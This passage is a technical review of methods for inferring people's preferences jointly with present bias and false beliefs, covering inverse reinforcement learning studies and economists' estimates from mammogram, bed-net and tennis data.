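The paper's main example is a small grid map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Branch D1 is slightly closer to the starting point, while D2 lies beside the shortest route to the café. Each restaurant can have an immediate reward, which arrives with the meal, and a delayed one, which arrives a step later. With these two rewards, the model can represent food that is tempting at the time but less good overall.

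Alice takes the shortest route towards the café, then turns off and eats at D2. If D1 and D2 are equally good, an unbiased planner would have gone to D1 for a donut or kept walking to the café. Under the model, either Alice's choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a donut, or she wouldn't have set out for it. She can't value it much more, or she would have resisted the donut.

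A simplified example with invented distances shows how narrow this range is. Suppose D1 is four steps from the start, and the route to the café reaches a junction after four steps. From the junction, D2 is one step away and the café's reward is four steps away. A naive planner without noise then sets out for the café and turns off at D2 only if the café's reward, as a multiple of the donut's, is between (1 + 8k)/(1 + 4k) and (1 + 4k)/(1 + k).

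| Discount strength k | Café's reward as a multiple of the donut's |
|---|---|
| 0 | No value fits |
| 0.5 | 1.67 to 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 to 2.50 |
| 4 | 1.94 to 3.40 |

Assuming no noise, Alice's walk shows which of the two rewards is larger and rules out k = 0, but it doesn't determine k or how much the rewards differ. A café worth 1.95 donuts fits the last three rows, and with a stronger discount the café can be worth even more. Evans and colleagues therefore report a distribution over all five components instead of a single estimate.

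Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She foresees that she would give in at D2, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids it. Her route limits how large or small the café's reward can be, given the discount strength k. She would have gone directly to a donut store if the café were worth little, and she could have taken the shorter route past D2 without giving in if it were worth a great deal relative to k.

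The layout of the map makes Beth's bias visible. Evans and colleagues note that without the longer route, she would probably go straight to D1, because she knows she would end up with a donut anyway. An unbiased person who prefers donuts would do the same. Even after seeing many such walks, a researcher could not tell that Beth wanted the café.

### When the person may be mistaken about the world

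Beth's detour has another explanation if the noodle shop is closed and she may not know it. She could have set out for noodles, found the shop shut and carried on to the café. To allow for this, Evans and colleagues replace the known state with a belief, which the person updates by Bayes' rule after each observation o:

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)

The planner then averages expected utility over the states the person considers possible, taking into account what the person expects to see and believe later. The naive and sophisticated versions still differ only in the delay they use to predict the next action.

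Inferences about Beth's rewards now also depend on what she believed. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, her route is most plausible if she likes noodles a lot. If she thought it was closed, her route is no evidence of how much she likes them. The posterior includes both possibilities, alongside sophistication and high noise. One walk isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but a second might help if Beth knew by then that the shop was closed. Taking the detour again would count against the noodle explanation.

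### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested these inferences by asking people to interpret the same drawings. In the first experiment, 120 subjects knew that the person in the drawing had accurate knowledge, and had already seen two episodes suggesting that the person preferred the café. They then saw either Alice's walk or Beth's and scored four explanations from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. Alternatives such as wanting variety, liking a long walk or preferring donuts scored lower.

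These subjects did not have to infer a bias and a preference together, because the earlier episodes had largely shown them the preference. The experimenters also included temptation in the list of explanations subjects were given, although they drew that list from the most common free responses in a pilot study.

The second experiment removed both kinds of help. Subjects saw one walk with no earlier episodes and no assurance that the person was well informed, and wrote their own explanations. There were 31 subjects for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. Evans and colleagues sorted most of the answers into four categories that the model can also express:

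| Explanation | Condition in the model |
|---|---|
| Didn't know that D1 was open | Belief that D1 is open is below 0.15 |
| Wrongly thought the noodle shop was open | Belief that it is open is above 0.85 |
| Likes D2 better than D1 | Reward of D2 exceeds reward of D1 |
| Gave in to temptation or avoided it | Planner is naive or sophisticated |

For each walk, the people and the model ranked the same three of the four explanations highest, in any order. This is modest support, because two random rankings would have the same top three a quarter of the time.

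Without evidence about what someone already likes, both people and the model rated false beliefs and ordinary preferences above time inconsistency. The model does so because time inconsistency explains these walks only if the rewards fall within a narrow range. In the simplified version of Alice's walk with k = 1, only about 8% of reward pairs fall in that range if each reward is uniform between 0 and the same maximum. If D2's reward can differ from D1's, D2 is the best of the three options in a third of cases, and an unbiased person would go there. Uniform priors therefore give less weight to explanations that need finely balanced rewards.

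The third experiment comes closest to testing joint inference. Fifty subjects saw the three episodes described earlier, two ending at the donut store and one at the café, and were asked which place the person preferred. The café got 54% of the answers, close to the model's 0.59.

Evans and colleagues present this as agreement, and it does count against the idea that people simply tally choices, since nearly everyone would then have named the donut store. But 54% is 27 people out of 50, which is what one might expect from guessing. The paper reports a 95% interval of 7 points either side. If each person answered once, 7 points is only one standard error, and the interval should be about 14 points either side. Both intervals include 50%.

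The two figures are also not quite comparable, because the model's 0.59 is a degree of confidence and the 54% is a share of people. If every subject had reasoned exactly like the model and named the likelier preference, all 50 would have named the café. The model's figure also depends on its prior, and it rises above 0.59 when the prior makes high noise less probable.

### A drawing has no true preference

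Alice, the person in these experiments, was fictional and represented only by a path on a map, so nobody could check whether she really preferred the café. The experiments therefore measure whether the model attributes preferences and biases as people do. They provide no evidence that it recovers what a real person wants. Evans and colleagues assume that people are experts at judging preferences in simple, familiar situations, and they list finding an alternative to human judgement among their priorities for further work.

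There is some independent evidence that people notice present bias in others. Fedyk (2025), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, had participants do a tedious task online and estimated their present bias with a parameter β, where 1 means no bias and lower values mean more. The participants' actual β was 0.82. They put other people's β at 0.87, close to the actual value, and their own at 1.03, so they saw no bias in themselves.

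This makes other people more credible judges than the demonstrator. But Fedyk measured beliefs about the typical strength of a bias. Judging which of two things a particular person wants is harder, and a judge who is right about the average person's β could still be wrong about what Alice wants.

### The menu of planners

The data determined, at most, the person's rewards, beliefs, k, α and planner type. Evans and colleagues themselves specified the hyperbolic discount curve, Bayesian updating of beliefs, the ranges of the priors and the three possible planners. Shah and colleagues therefore describe this as a method for particular biases that the researcher already knows about. Ten years later, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, still assume the general form of the person's planning.

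This set of planner types leaves out some likely cases. O'Donoghue and Rabin think that real people combine sophistication and naivety. Some join savings clubs to restrict their future choices, which only a sophisticated person would want, while others repeatedly predict that tomorrow they will have the willpower to quit smoking. A person who foresees half of their bias matches neither of the two discounting planners. Skalse and Abate define another missing type, the resolute planner, who discounts hyperbolically but sticks to the original plan, for example by buying a gym membership and then exercising.

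Errors in forecasting can produce the same discount curve. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models people who are perfectly patient but forecast future rewards with random error, and who sensibly give less weight to less reliable forecasts. If the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay, they behave as if they discounted hyperbolically, and they reverse their preferences too. Alice's change of course could therefore come from temptation or from a more accurate forecast of the donut store's reward as she approached it. Beth's detour is more informative about the cause, because people who merely forecast with error have no desire to restrict their future choices.

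Inferring a person's discount curve correctly doesn't determine which of their preferences matter. When Evans and colleagues say that someone prefers the café, they mean that its undiscounted reward is higher. This is a normative assumption, because it favours the preferences the person had when planning the walk over the ones they have outside D2. O'Donoghue and Rabin also favour this long-run view in most situations, but acknowledge that comparing a person's welfare across conflicting preferences is "in principle problematic".

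### When the bias is already known

Skalse and Abate prove that, for a hyperbolic discounter in nearly every environment where each episode must end, some other reward function produces the same behaviour as the true one but calls for a different course of action once the bias is removed. This holds even if the researcher knows the policy, the planner type, the discount curve and α exactly. For an unbiased exponential discounter, the same knowledge would be enough to work out the best course of action, even though it doesn't determine the reward function uniquely.

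The gym provides a small example. Both of the reward functions below give 0 for going home.

| | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy benefits | Best course without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | −1 | −16 | 30 | Buy and exercise (total 13) |
| Second reward function | 1 | −1 | 0 | Buy and go home (total 1) |

The first person wants to be fit but gives in to laziness, while the second likes having a membership but gets nothing from exercise. In Skalse and Abate's version of the naive planner with k = 1, both people value buying at 1 and, once at the gym, exercising at −1, so they make every choice with the same probability. A helpful machine should encourage the first person to exercise and leave the second alone, but it could not work out which person it was dealing with, however much of this behaviour it observed.

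In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl make the problem easier by taking the reward function as given and inferring only the discount curve. They use the times at which a simulated person switches actions, since the two actions must be equally valuable at that point. In two simulated tasks, saving money and moving a point along a line, the fit was best near the true discount parameters.

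When the rewards are unknown, the researcher must either restrict what they could be or observe the person in a different situation. Assuming that nobody enjoys paying for a gym would rule out the second reward function. Watching the same person at a gym where the benefits arrive immediately would also distinguish the two. Exercising there is worth 14 under the first reward function and −1 under the second, so people with different reward functions would behave differently, provided that their rewards and way of planning did not change in the new situation.

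## Estimating present bias from economic choices

Economists have tried both remedies on data about real choices, restricting the possible rewards and comparing people in different situations. They want to predict how people would respond to untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. Because the rate had hardly varied, economists couldn't tell from past data what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred what Danes value in a car from the cars they owned and traded, then simulated other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions.

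Such forecasts use dynamic discrete choice models. In each period, a person is in some state, picks one of a few actions and receives a reward. The choices usually follow the Boltzmann formula with α fixed at 1, so the log-odds of two actions equal the difference in their values. Most of these models assume exponential discounting. A smaller group of studies adds present bias and tries to estimate it along with the rewards.

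### The quasi-hyperbolic model

Economists usually replace the hyperbolic curve with a simpler one. At each moment, the person values a stream of rewards at

R₀ + β(δR₁ + δ²R₂ + δ³R₃ + …)

where R₀ is the reward now and R₁ is the reward one period from now. The standard discount factor δ works like γ in exponential discounting. The present-bias factor β is an extra reduction that applies equally to everything after the present. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, rewards one, two and three periods away have weights of 0.67, 0.63 and 0.60, so most of the drop comes between now and the next period. If β = 1, the person discounts exponentially.

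A sophisticated person knows that their future selves will apply the same β, while a naive person expects them to apply a β of 1. Economists also allow for partial naivety, in which the person expects a β between its true value and 1.

### Any β and δ can fit

Suppose a researcher knows exactly how often people choose each action in each state. With |S| states and |A| actions, that is |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns that these numbers have to determine:

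1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

The unknowns are the discount factor, the rewards, and how likely the person thinks each action is to lead to each state. With 10 states and two actions, the researcher has 10 numbers from which to estimate 211 unknowns, even when the reward for one action in each state is treated as known.

Most of the unknowns are beliefs. Economists usually remove them by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which leaves 11 unknowns for 10 numbers. Adding β makes 12, and adding the β that a partially naive person expects to have makes 13. A study of tennis serves instead took the rewards as known and inferred the beliefs.

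*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020, posted in 2025) proves that, because of this shortfall, any β and δ can fit a sophisticated person's observed choices perfectly. If the reward for one action is set to zero in every state, exactly one reward function achieves this fit for each pair of β and δ.

The proof works backwards from the last period. There is no future after that period, so the log-odds of the choices are differences in rewards. One period earlier, the log-odds equal the difference in present rewards plus βδ times the difference in expected future value. The researcher has already worked out the future values, so for any βδ they can subtract the second term from the log-odds to get the difference in present rewards. The same step then gives the rewards for each earlier period. Abbring and colleagues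 prove a similar result for problems with no final period.

For example, suppose someone goes for a medical check-up half the time, and going raises the value of next year, the last in the model, by 4. The log-odds of going are zero, so the reward for going is −4βδ. If δ = 0.95, the reward is −3.8 for a person with no present bias and −2.66 for a person with β = 0.7. The same behaviour therefore fits both a person who strongly dislikes check-ups and one who dislikes them less but gives too little weight to next year. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem requires an unrestricted planner, but this ambiguity remains even when the researcher knows everything about the planner except β and δ.

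One solution is to assume a formula for the rewards with only a few adjustable numbers. *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2010) reviews several studies that did this. Fang and Silverman estimated β at 0.338 and δ at 0.88 for never-married mothers choosing between work and welfare. These values imply that a reward a year away counts for about 30% as much as an immediate one. Paserman estimated discounting from how long people stay unemployed and the wages they accept. His model implies that low-wage workers discount the next year at about 149%, but the results were sensitive to the formula he assumed for wage offers. If an assumed formula is wrong, the error can distort the estimate of β.

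### Exclusion restrictions

A less demanding assumption is that the researcher can find a variable that changes the future value of an action without changing its present reward. Economists call this an exclusion restriction, because it excludes that variable from the present reward.

Take two women deciding whether to have a mammogram. They are alike in everything that affects how unpleasant it is, but one has a family history that makes early detection more valuable to her. Suppose the mammogram raises her future value by 2 and the other woman's by 1. For each woman,

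log-odds of going = present reward + βδ × gain in future value

The present reward is the same in both equations, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

difference in log-odds = βδ × difference in the gains

If women like the first go 70% of the time and women like the second go 55% of the time, their log-odds of going are 0.85 and 0.20. The log-odds differ by 0.65 and the gains differ by 1, so βδ is 0.65. Substituting this into either equation gives a present reward of −0.45. The researcher can now separate dislike of the mammogram from neglect of the future, which would be impossible with data on only one type of woman.

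Researchers can make the same comparison with everyday purchases. Abbring and colleagues describe households choosing among four brands of margarine. The price of a rival brand today doesn't affect how much someone enjoys the brand they buy, but it helps predict the prices they will face later. If buying a brand creates a habit, the rival's price matters for today's choice, because a forward-looking shopper would avoid getting used to a brand that is likely to be expensive. The margarine data contain 3,400 pairs of situations that allow this comparison.

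Neither example separates β from δ. Comparisons made one period before the end reveal only their product, however many the researcher makes. Separating them takes at least three periods, because someone in the first period weights rewards in the second by βδ and rewards in the third by βδ². Once the researcher knows βδ, the response to rewards in the third period gives δ, and dividing βδ by δ gives β.

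Abbring and colleagues show that two suitable exclusion restrictions normally leave a finite number of possible pairs of β and δ, and only one pair in their three-period example. Each pair comes with its own reward function. So in principle, a researcher with enough data can learn the rewards and the bias together.

### Why β and δ remain hard to separate

In practice, very different values of β and δ predict almost the same choices. The table compares two people.

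| β | δ | Weight one period ahead (βδ) | Weight two periods ahead (βδ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 | 0.632 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.664 | 0.551 |

No realistic amount of data would distinguish the two agents by how they respond to next period's rewards. Their responses to rewards two periods away differ only slightly. If an action brings no reward now and a reward of 1 after two periods, one agent chooses it over doing nothing 65% of the time and the other 63%. In practice the difference is usually even smaller, because someone's current action often only slightly affects where they will be two periods later.

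Abbring and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulating a million people over three periods, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. When they used the exact choice probabilities, they recovered both values. They then generated 100 data sets with ordinary sampling error. The estimates of β and δ spread out along the curve βδ = 0.4, so their product was fairly accurate but the separate values were not.

They also fitted a model without present bias to the simulated choices, and it gave a δ of 0.40. A researcher who assumed exponential discounting would therefore mistake a present-biased person for an extremely impatient one. The same mistake could affect estimates from the margarine data. An earlier analysis that assumed exponential discounting put δ at 0.41 per week, which means a reward four weeks away would count for less than 3% of its value. Few people are that impatient about everything, so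 the 0.41 may partly reflect a low β. The posted paper leaves out the estimates with present bias because the surviving authors no longer had access to the data and nobody had cleared the results for release.

Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, gets further information from how choices change as a final period approaches. He assumes that an action's reward in a given state never changes, so any change in behaviour must come from having less future to consider. The pattern of change depends on β and δ. He proves that it determines both uniquely for a sophisticated person with correct beliefs, if the choices vary enough over time and the data cover at least 3J − 1 periods, where J is the number of states. Twenty states, for example, require 59 periods. Some pairs of actions or states must also have equal rewards, which the researcher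 can ensure by setting one action's reward to zero in every state.

The proof doesn't make the estimates precise. Tsubota simulated people with five states over 16 periods and assumed that the reward was a straight-line function of the state:

| Quantity | True value | Standard error, 2,000 people | Standard error, 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward when the state is 0 | 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
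| Change in reward per state | −0.2 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| δ | 0.9 | 0.288 | 0.152 |
| β | 0.85 | 0.302 | 0.197 |

Tsubota considers this a good performance, and the averages approach the true values as the sample grows. But even with 10,000 people, the standard error of β is larger than the distance between 0.85 and 1, so a typical data set of that size could not show that these people were present-biased.

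### Preference reversals and commitment

Abbring and colleagues attribute the imprecision to the kind of choice that exclusion restrictions use. They suggest looking for preference reversals, the defining feature of present bias, as laboratory experiments do. In an example from the economist Richard Thaler, someone prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow, but prefers two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year.

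Suppose two apples are worth twice as much as one. Choosing one apple today then means that 2βδ < 1. In the choice about next year, β applies to both options and cancels out, so choosing to wait means that 2δ > 1. Together, the choices imply that βδ < 1/2 < δ, which is possible only if β < 1. A choice about the distant future would also clearly distinguish the two people in the table above, who respond nearly identically to next period's rewards. For each period of extra delay, one multiplies the value of the later option by 0.95 and the other by 0.83.

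This reasoning still requires the researcher to assume that an apple is equally rewarding whenever the person eats it. Someone who is hungry today and doesn't expect to be hungry next year could make the same choices without any present bias.

Demand for commitment, such as joining a savings club, is another possible sign of present bias. Abbring and colleagues think such behaviour may be more informative than exclusion restrictions, but they knew of nobody who had formally used it to identify β in a dynamic discrete choice model.

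### Mammograms

Fang and Wang applied exclusion restrictions to real mammogram decisions. Nearly a quarter of the women they studied did not follow the guidelines on having mammograms. In the model, a mammogram is immediately unpleasant, mostly because of discomfort and worry, and can lower the chance of dying or being in bad health two years later. The variables that affect only the future include whether the woman's mother is still alive or died after the age of 70. The mother's survival helps predict the daughter's health, and Fang and Wang assume it doesn't affect how unpleasant the mammogram is.

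In a study of mammogram decisions, women's present-bias parameter β was estimated at about 0.72, and the β they expected of their future selves at about 0.99. If these figures are right, women put off mammograms because of present bias and hardly realise that they will do so again.

The exclusion restriction may not hold. A woman whose mother died young may find screening more frightening, which would lower its present reward. If the fear offset part of the extra benefit, her choices would respond less to the future than the model predicts, and the estimate of βδ would be too low.

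In the version of their paper published in 2015, Fang and Wang claimed to prove that almost every data set their model could generate determines the rewards, δ, β and the expected β. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, show that this claim is void, with no implications for whether the data determine any of these quantities.

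The proof relies on having more equations than unknowns, which happens with enough exclusion restrictions. Almost no conceivable data set then satisfies all the equations, and Fang and Wang concluded that when one does, only the true values can be the solution. But their theorem covers only "almost all" conceivable data sets, and the exceptions it allows include every data set that the model can generate, so it doesn't apply to any of the relevant ones.

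Abbring and Daljord illustrate the gap with a model that has two unknowns, a₁ and a₂, and three measurements, each equal to a₁ + a₂. Under the claim, the model would count as identified because it has more equations than unknowns, but the measurements determine only the sum. Similarly, β and δ can't be separated when the data determine only their product.

The estimates could still be right even though the proof is flawed. Abbring and colleagues think the mammogram model may be identified, though their method covers only sophisticated people. It doesn't readily extend to women who expect to have a β of 0.99 but act on one of 0.72. Choice data don't include what a naive person expects to do later, which is also why Tsubota restricts his proof to sophisticated people.

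### Bed nets

Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, addressed the shortage of information by collecting more data. They studied households in malarial areas of rural Odisha, India, that could buy insecticide-treated bed nets on credit. The nets needed regular re-treatment to keep working. People expected malaria to be costly and believed strongly that the nets would prevent it, but nearly half of the households bought none.

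The researchers asked people what they expected to happen and used the answers for their exclusion restriction. Two households in the same situation might differ, for instance, in how much they expect a net to lower their risk of malaria. This difference affects the future value of a net but not the cost of buying it today. By using reported beliefs, the researchers also avoid having to assume that people's expectations are correct.

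They also asked questions about time preferences, to help work out which households were time-consistent, naive or sophisticated. They treat the answers as imperfect clues. The chance that a household with given answers buys a net is

P(buy | answers) = Σ P(type | answers) × P(buy | type)

where the sum runs over the types. The key assumption is that once the type is known, the answers carry no further information about the purchase. Groups of households with different answers then contain different mixtures of the same types, and comparing the groups reveals how each type behaves.

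About a third of the households were time-consistent, half were naive and a sixth were sophisticated. The estimated β was 0.06 for naive households and 0.16 for sophisticated ones. With δ near 1, a β of 0.06 means that a future benefit must be about 17 times as large as a present cost to seem worthwhile. For the median household, under-investment in nets due to present bias raised expected malaria costs by about four times the price of a net. Multiplied by either β, these added costs are less than the price of a net, so not buying one seems sensible at the moment of choice.

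These values are very low. Fedyk estimated 0.82 from a tedious online task, and Fang and Wang estimated 0.72. Mahajan and colleagues allowed the types to have different rewards and found that assuming the same rewards for everyone made the bias look even stronger. But the method measures how strongly purchases respond to reported beliefs. If some people answered the questions carelessly, their purchases would be only weakly related to their answers, and they could look present-biased when they weren't. For naive households, the general version of the method gives only a range for the time preferences, and getting a single number requires further assumptions.

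The study also tested commitment by offering households a choice between a standard contract, with the option of paying for re-treatment later, and one that included two re-treatments from the start. Sophisticated households should have wanted the second contract to protect themselves from their own procrastination, but it didn't particularly appeal to them, and naive households were more likely to buy it. One possible reason is that a naive household expects to re-treat its net, so it sees no disadvantage in paying in advance. The model assigns households to types, so a classification error could also produce this pattern. Either way, researchers can't assume that people who choose commitment are sophisticated.

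### When β and δ are known

Given perfect measurements of β and δ, the theorem of Abbring and colleagues implies that exactly one reward function fits the choices, but only because they set the reward for one action in each state to zero. Choices can't test this convention, and without it, the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate found for hyperbolic discounters returns.

The gym example shows how much the convention matters. A naive person with k = 1 values buying a membership at 1 and, once at the gym, values exercising at −1 and going home at 0. The person's choices depend only on these values, so no amount of data can reveal more than the 1 and the −1.

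The two reward functions that the previous section compared belong to an endless family. Let the benefits have any reward E. The person behaves in exactly the same way if

exercising = −1 − E/2

buying = 1 − max(0, E/12 − 1/2)

| Benefits (E) | Exercising | Buying | Exercising plus benefits, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | −7 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 30 | −16 | −1 | 14 |

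Without discounting, exercising is the better choice whenever E is above 2. The choices don't reveal E, so they can't show whether this person should exercise. The economists' convention would arbitrarily set the reward for enjoying the benefits to zero, since that is the only action available at the last step. A researcher using the convention would conclude that this person simply likes having a membership, even if they badly want to be fit.

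The same convention does less harm for an exponential discounter than for a present-biased person, for whom it can produce the wrong advice even if the environment stays the same. An exponential discounter who values exercising at −1 after discounting is better off going home by their own standards, whatever E is. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong convention can still produce wrong predictions if the environment changes.

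The theorem that the previous section gave for hyperbolic discounting also covers other discount functions. Skalse and Abate prove it for Boltzmann versions of the naive, sophisticated and resolute planners. Let d(t) be the weight on a reward t steps away, and let γ be the exponential discount factor that the researcher would like to use in place of d. The theorem has three conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.
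- The person's choices affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the end.
- The weight on the next step relative to the present, d(1)/d(0), is not equal to γ.

Under these conditions, every reward function has at least one counterpart that produces the same policy but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ. The researcher therefore can't determine which actions would be optimal without the bias, or predict how the person would behave with another discount function that gives the next step a different weight. If the two discount functions give the next step the same weight and differ only later, Skalse and Abate prove that this failure occurs in some environments, but they don't prove that it occurs in nearly all of them.

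In the quasi-hyperbolic model, d(1)/d(0) is βδ, while the natural standard for an unbiased person is δ. The two differ whenever β is less than 1, so the theorem applies to anyone with present bias, however slight.

Skalse and Abate show that the choices of naive and sophisticated planners still determine the value of every action up to one unknown number per state. In the gym example, the reward for going home is known, which leaves only E to measure. A researcher who measured E another way, perhaps by asking people what being fit is worth to them, could work out the remaining rewards. Households in Odisha, for example, reported what they expected malaria to cost them.

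## Inferring false beliefs along with goals

The researchers in Odisha could ask households what they expected a bed net to do, but most records of behaviour contain only choices. A choice depends on both what a person wants and what they think their actions will do, so someone with false beliefs about their actions can appear to have odd preferences.

Suppose a drinks machine has two buttons. The left one gives tea 20% of the time and coffee 80% of the time, and the right one does the reverse. A customer mistakenly believes the odds are the other way round and usually presses the left button. We would infer that the customer likes coffee if we assumed they knew the true odds, but that they like tea if we accounted for their false belief.

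Let b be the customer's probability that the left button gives tea, and 1 − b their probability that the right one does. For a Boltzmann-rational customer with α = 1,

log-odds of pressing left = (2b − 1) × (reward for tea − reward for coffee)

If the customer presses left 73% of the time, the log-odds of pressing left are 1. This implies that tea is worth 1.67 less than coffee if we use the true b of 0.2, but 1.67 more if we use the believed b of 0.8.

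The choices determine only the product of the two factors. Since 2b − 1 lies between −1 and 1, every difference in reward of at least 1, in either direction, fits the choices under some belief. The researcher learns that the customer cares which drink they get, but not which one they prefer.

A diner who doesn't know that a noodle shop is closed will find out on arriving, and the coffee customer would probably notice the mistake after a few cups. But some false beliefs about the effects of actions persist despite a lot of practice. For example, people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia despite a lifetime of watching things move. To correct for such a mistake, a researcher has to find out either the person's beliefs or their goals some other way.

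### Assuming that beliefs are correct

Economists usually assume that people's expectations are correct, which lets them estimate people's beliefs from recorded outcomes. Rawat and Rust call this assumption of rational expectations a strong identifying assumption, and standard IRL also relies on it. A researcher who made it about the customer at the drinks machine would infer the opposite of the customer's real preference.

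Rational expectations also make it possible to learn about the world from someone's choices. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, introduced a method known as SERD. It has three unknowns: the reward function, the real dynamics (how likely each action is to lead to each state), and the dynamics the person believes in. The probability of the data is a product over time steps of

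P(action | state, reward, believed dynamics) × P(next state | state, action, real dynamics)

In this form, the method allows for false beliefs, but in their experiments Herman and colleagues set the believed dynamics equal to the real ones. Under that assumption, each choice carries information about the world as well as the reward. If an expert takes the long way round a forest, the forest is probably hard to cross, even if nobody has tried.

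They tested this with a simulated expert on a grid made from a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. SERD needed far fewer demonstrations to predict the expert's behaviour than two IRL methods that learned the dynamics only from recorded moves. It also estimated the dynamics more accurately, and it predicted behaviour better on a second map too.

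These gains depend on the expert being right about the forest. An expert who wrongly thought it impassable would take the same detour, and SERD would tend to estimate that the forest is harder to cross than it is. Herman and colleagues left it to future work to distinguish an expert's beliefs from the truth.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

The alternative is to start with tasks whose rewards are already known. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) watch a person perform such tasks and infer the person's beliefs about what actions do. They then use those beliefs to infer what the person wants in other tasks.

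At the drinks machine, the researcher could pay the customer a bonus worth 2 for each tea they fetch for a stranger. If the customer presses left 77% of the time, the log-odds are 1.2. Dividing by the bonus gives 2b − 1 = 0.6, so b is 0.8. Using this b to interpret the customer's choices for themselves gives the correct answer, that they prefer tea by 1.67. The calculation assumes that the customer holds the same belief in both tasks and plans well given that belief. Reddy and colleagues make both assumptions, and consider fixed beliefs reasonable for people who have practised with a system and still find it unintuitive.

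In longer tasks, recorded outcomes are not enough to learn these beliefs, because they show what happened after an action and not what the person expected to happen. Reddy and colleagues get at the expectations through the Q-values. For known task i, with believed dynamics T,

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[ Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′) ], with s′ drawn from T

Vᵢ(s) = ln Σ exp Qᵢ(s, a)

Here V is a softened maximum over actions. The algorithm adjusts the Q-values and T together to minimise

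−Σ ln P(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ (error in the equation for Q)²

The first sum is small when the Q-values make the person's actions likely. The second sum, which is weighted by ρ, is small when the Q-values follow from the known rewards and the proposed beliefs. Each task has its own Q-values, but all the tasks share one T.

Even with known rewards, one task may not be enough to identify a person's beliefs. If the person always heads for the same target, a belief that each action leads straight there could explain everything they do. With several targets, a single set of beliefs has to explain movement in different directions. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs so that the person could only mistake one real action for another, such as thinking that "left" does what "down" really does. Their algorithm can in principle run without known rewards, but they found that the correct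 beliefs were then usually too difficult to learn.

The researchers tested the method on simulated people whose beliefs they had chosen. In a 49-square grid, the simulated person mixed up the four direction buttons. The inferred beliefs became more accurate with more known tasks. The beliefs were much easier to learn when the person confused the buttons in the same way everywhere than when the confusion varied from place to place. Restricting the beliefs to mix-ups between real actions helped in the first case but had mixed effects in the second.

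In another simulation, the arrow keys changed an object's acceleration, but the person thought that they set its velocity and that inertia didn't exist. The algorithm correctly inferred this belief from 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 targets.

A third simulation tested whether the inferred beliefs help to recover an unknown reward. Reddy and colleagues gave the same IRL algorithm either the true dynamics or the beliefs about the dynamics that they had inferred from tasks with known rewards. The algorithm failed to learn the new reward with the true dynamics but learned it accurately with the inferred beliefs.

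### Helping people land a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues also recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a task with a known reward. Each person played 45 episodes with assistance and 45 without. Players behaved as if they underestimated gravity, and the beliefs that best fitted their actions matched a slower version of the game.

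To assist a player, the software worked out where the player's action would have taken the craft in this slower game, then took the real action whose result came closest. Assisted players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Players also rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the game carried out their intended actions, and the average rose from 2.75 without assistance to 5.25 with it.

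Nobody can directly observe a real player's beliefs, so Reddy and colleagues treat the success of the assistance as evidence that they inferred the beliefs accurately. This evidence is weak because the assistance cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would also help a player who understood the physics perfectly but had slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues themselves suggest that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the real one is too demanding. The assistance can help someone land whether they misunderstand the physics or just simplify it, but working out what they believe requires telling these cases apart.

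The study also didn't test whether the method can discover what a real person wants, because the researchers knew from the start that everyone was trying to land between the flags.

### What tennis servers believe

Professional tennis provides a known reward outside the laboratory. One player serves throughout a service game, which ends when either player has won at least four points and leads by two. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) assume that the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and infer the server's beliefs from whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body.

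For each direction, the server has beliefs about the probability that the serve lands in and the probability of winning the rally if it does. Top players vary their direction. If a server is trying to win and makes few random errors in choosing a direction, they must think the directions they use are about equally good. The outcomes of past serves show whether they are. Anderson and colleagues fit the beliefs to both the outcomes and the choices, so the inferred beliefs differ from the true probabilities only as much as needed to explain the choices.

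The inferred beliefs also depend on how far ahead the server plans. Anderson and colleagues tried three versions, in which the server maximises the chance of winning the current serve, the current point or the whole service game. For each version, the table gives the chance of winning a service game implied by the inferred beliefs.

| Server and receiver | Games actually won | Plans for the serve | Plans for the point | Plans for the game |
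|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 78.6% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 64.1% |
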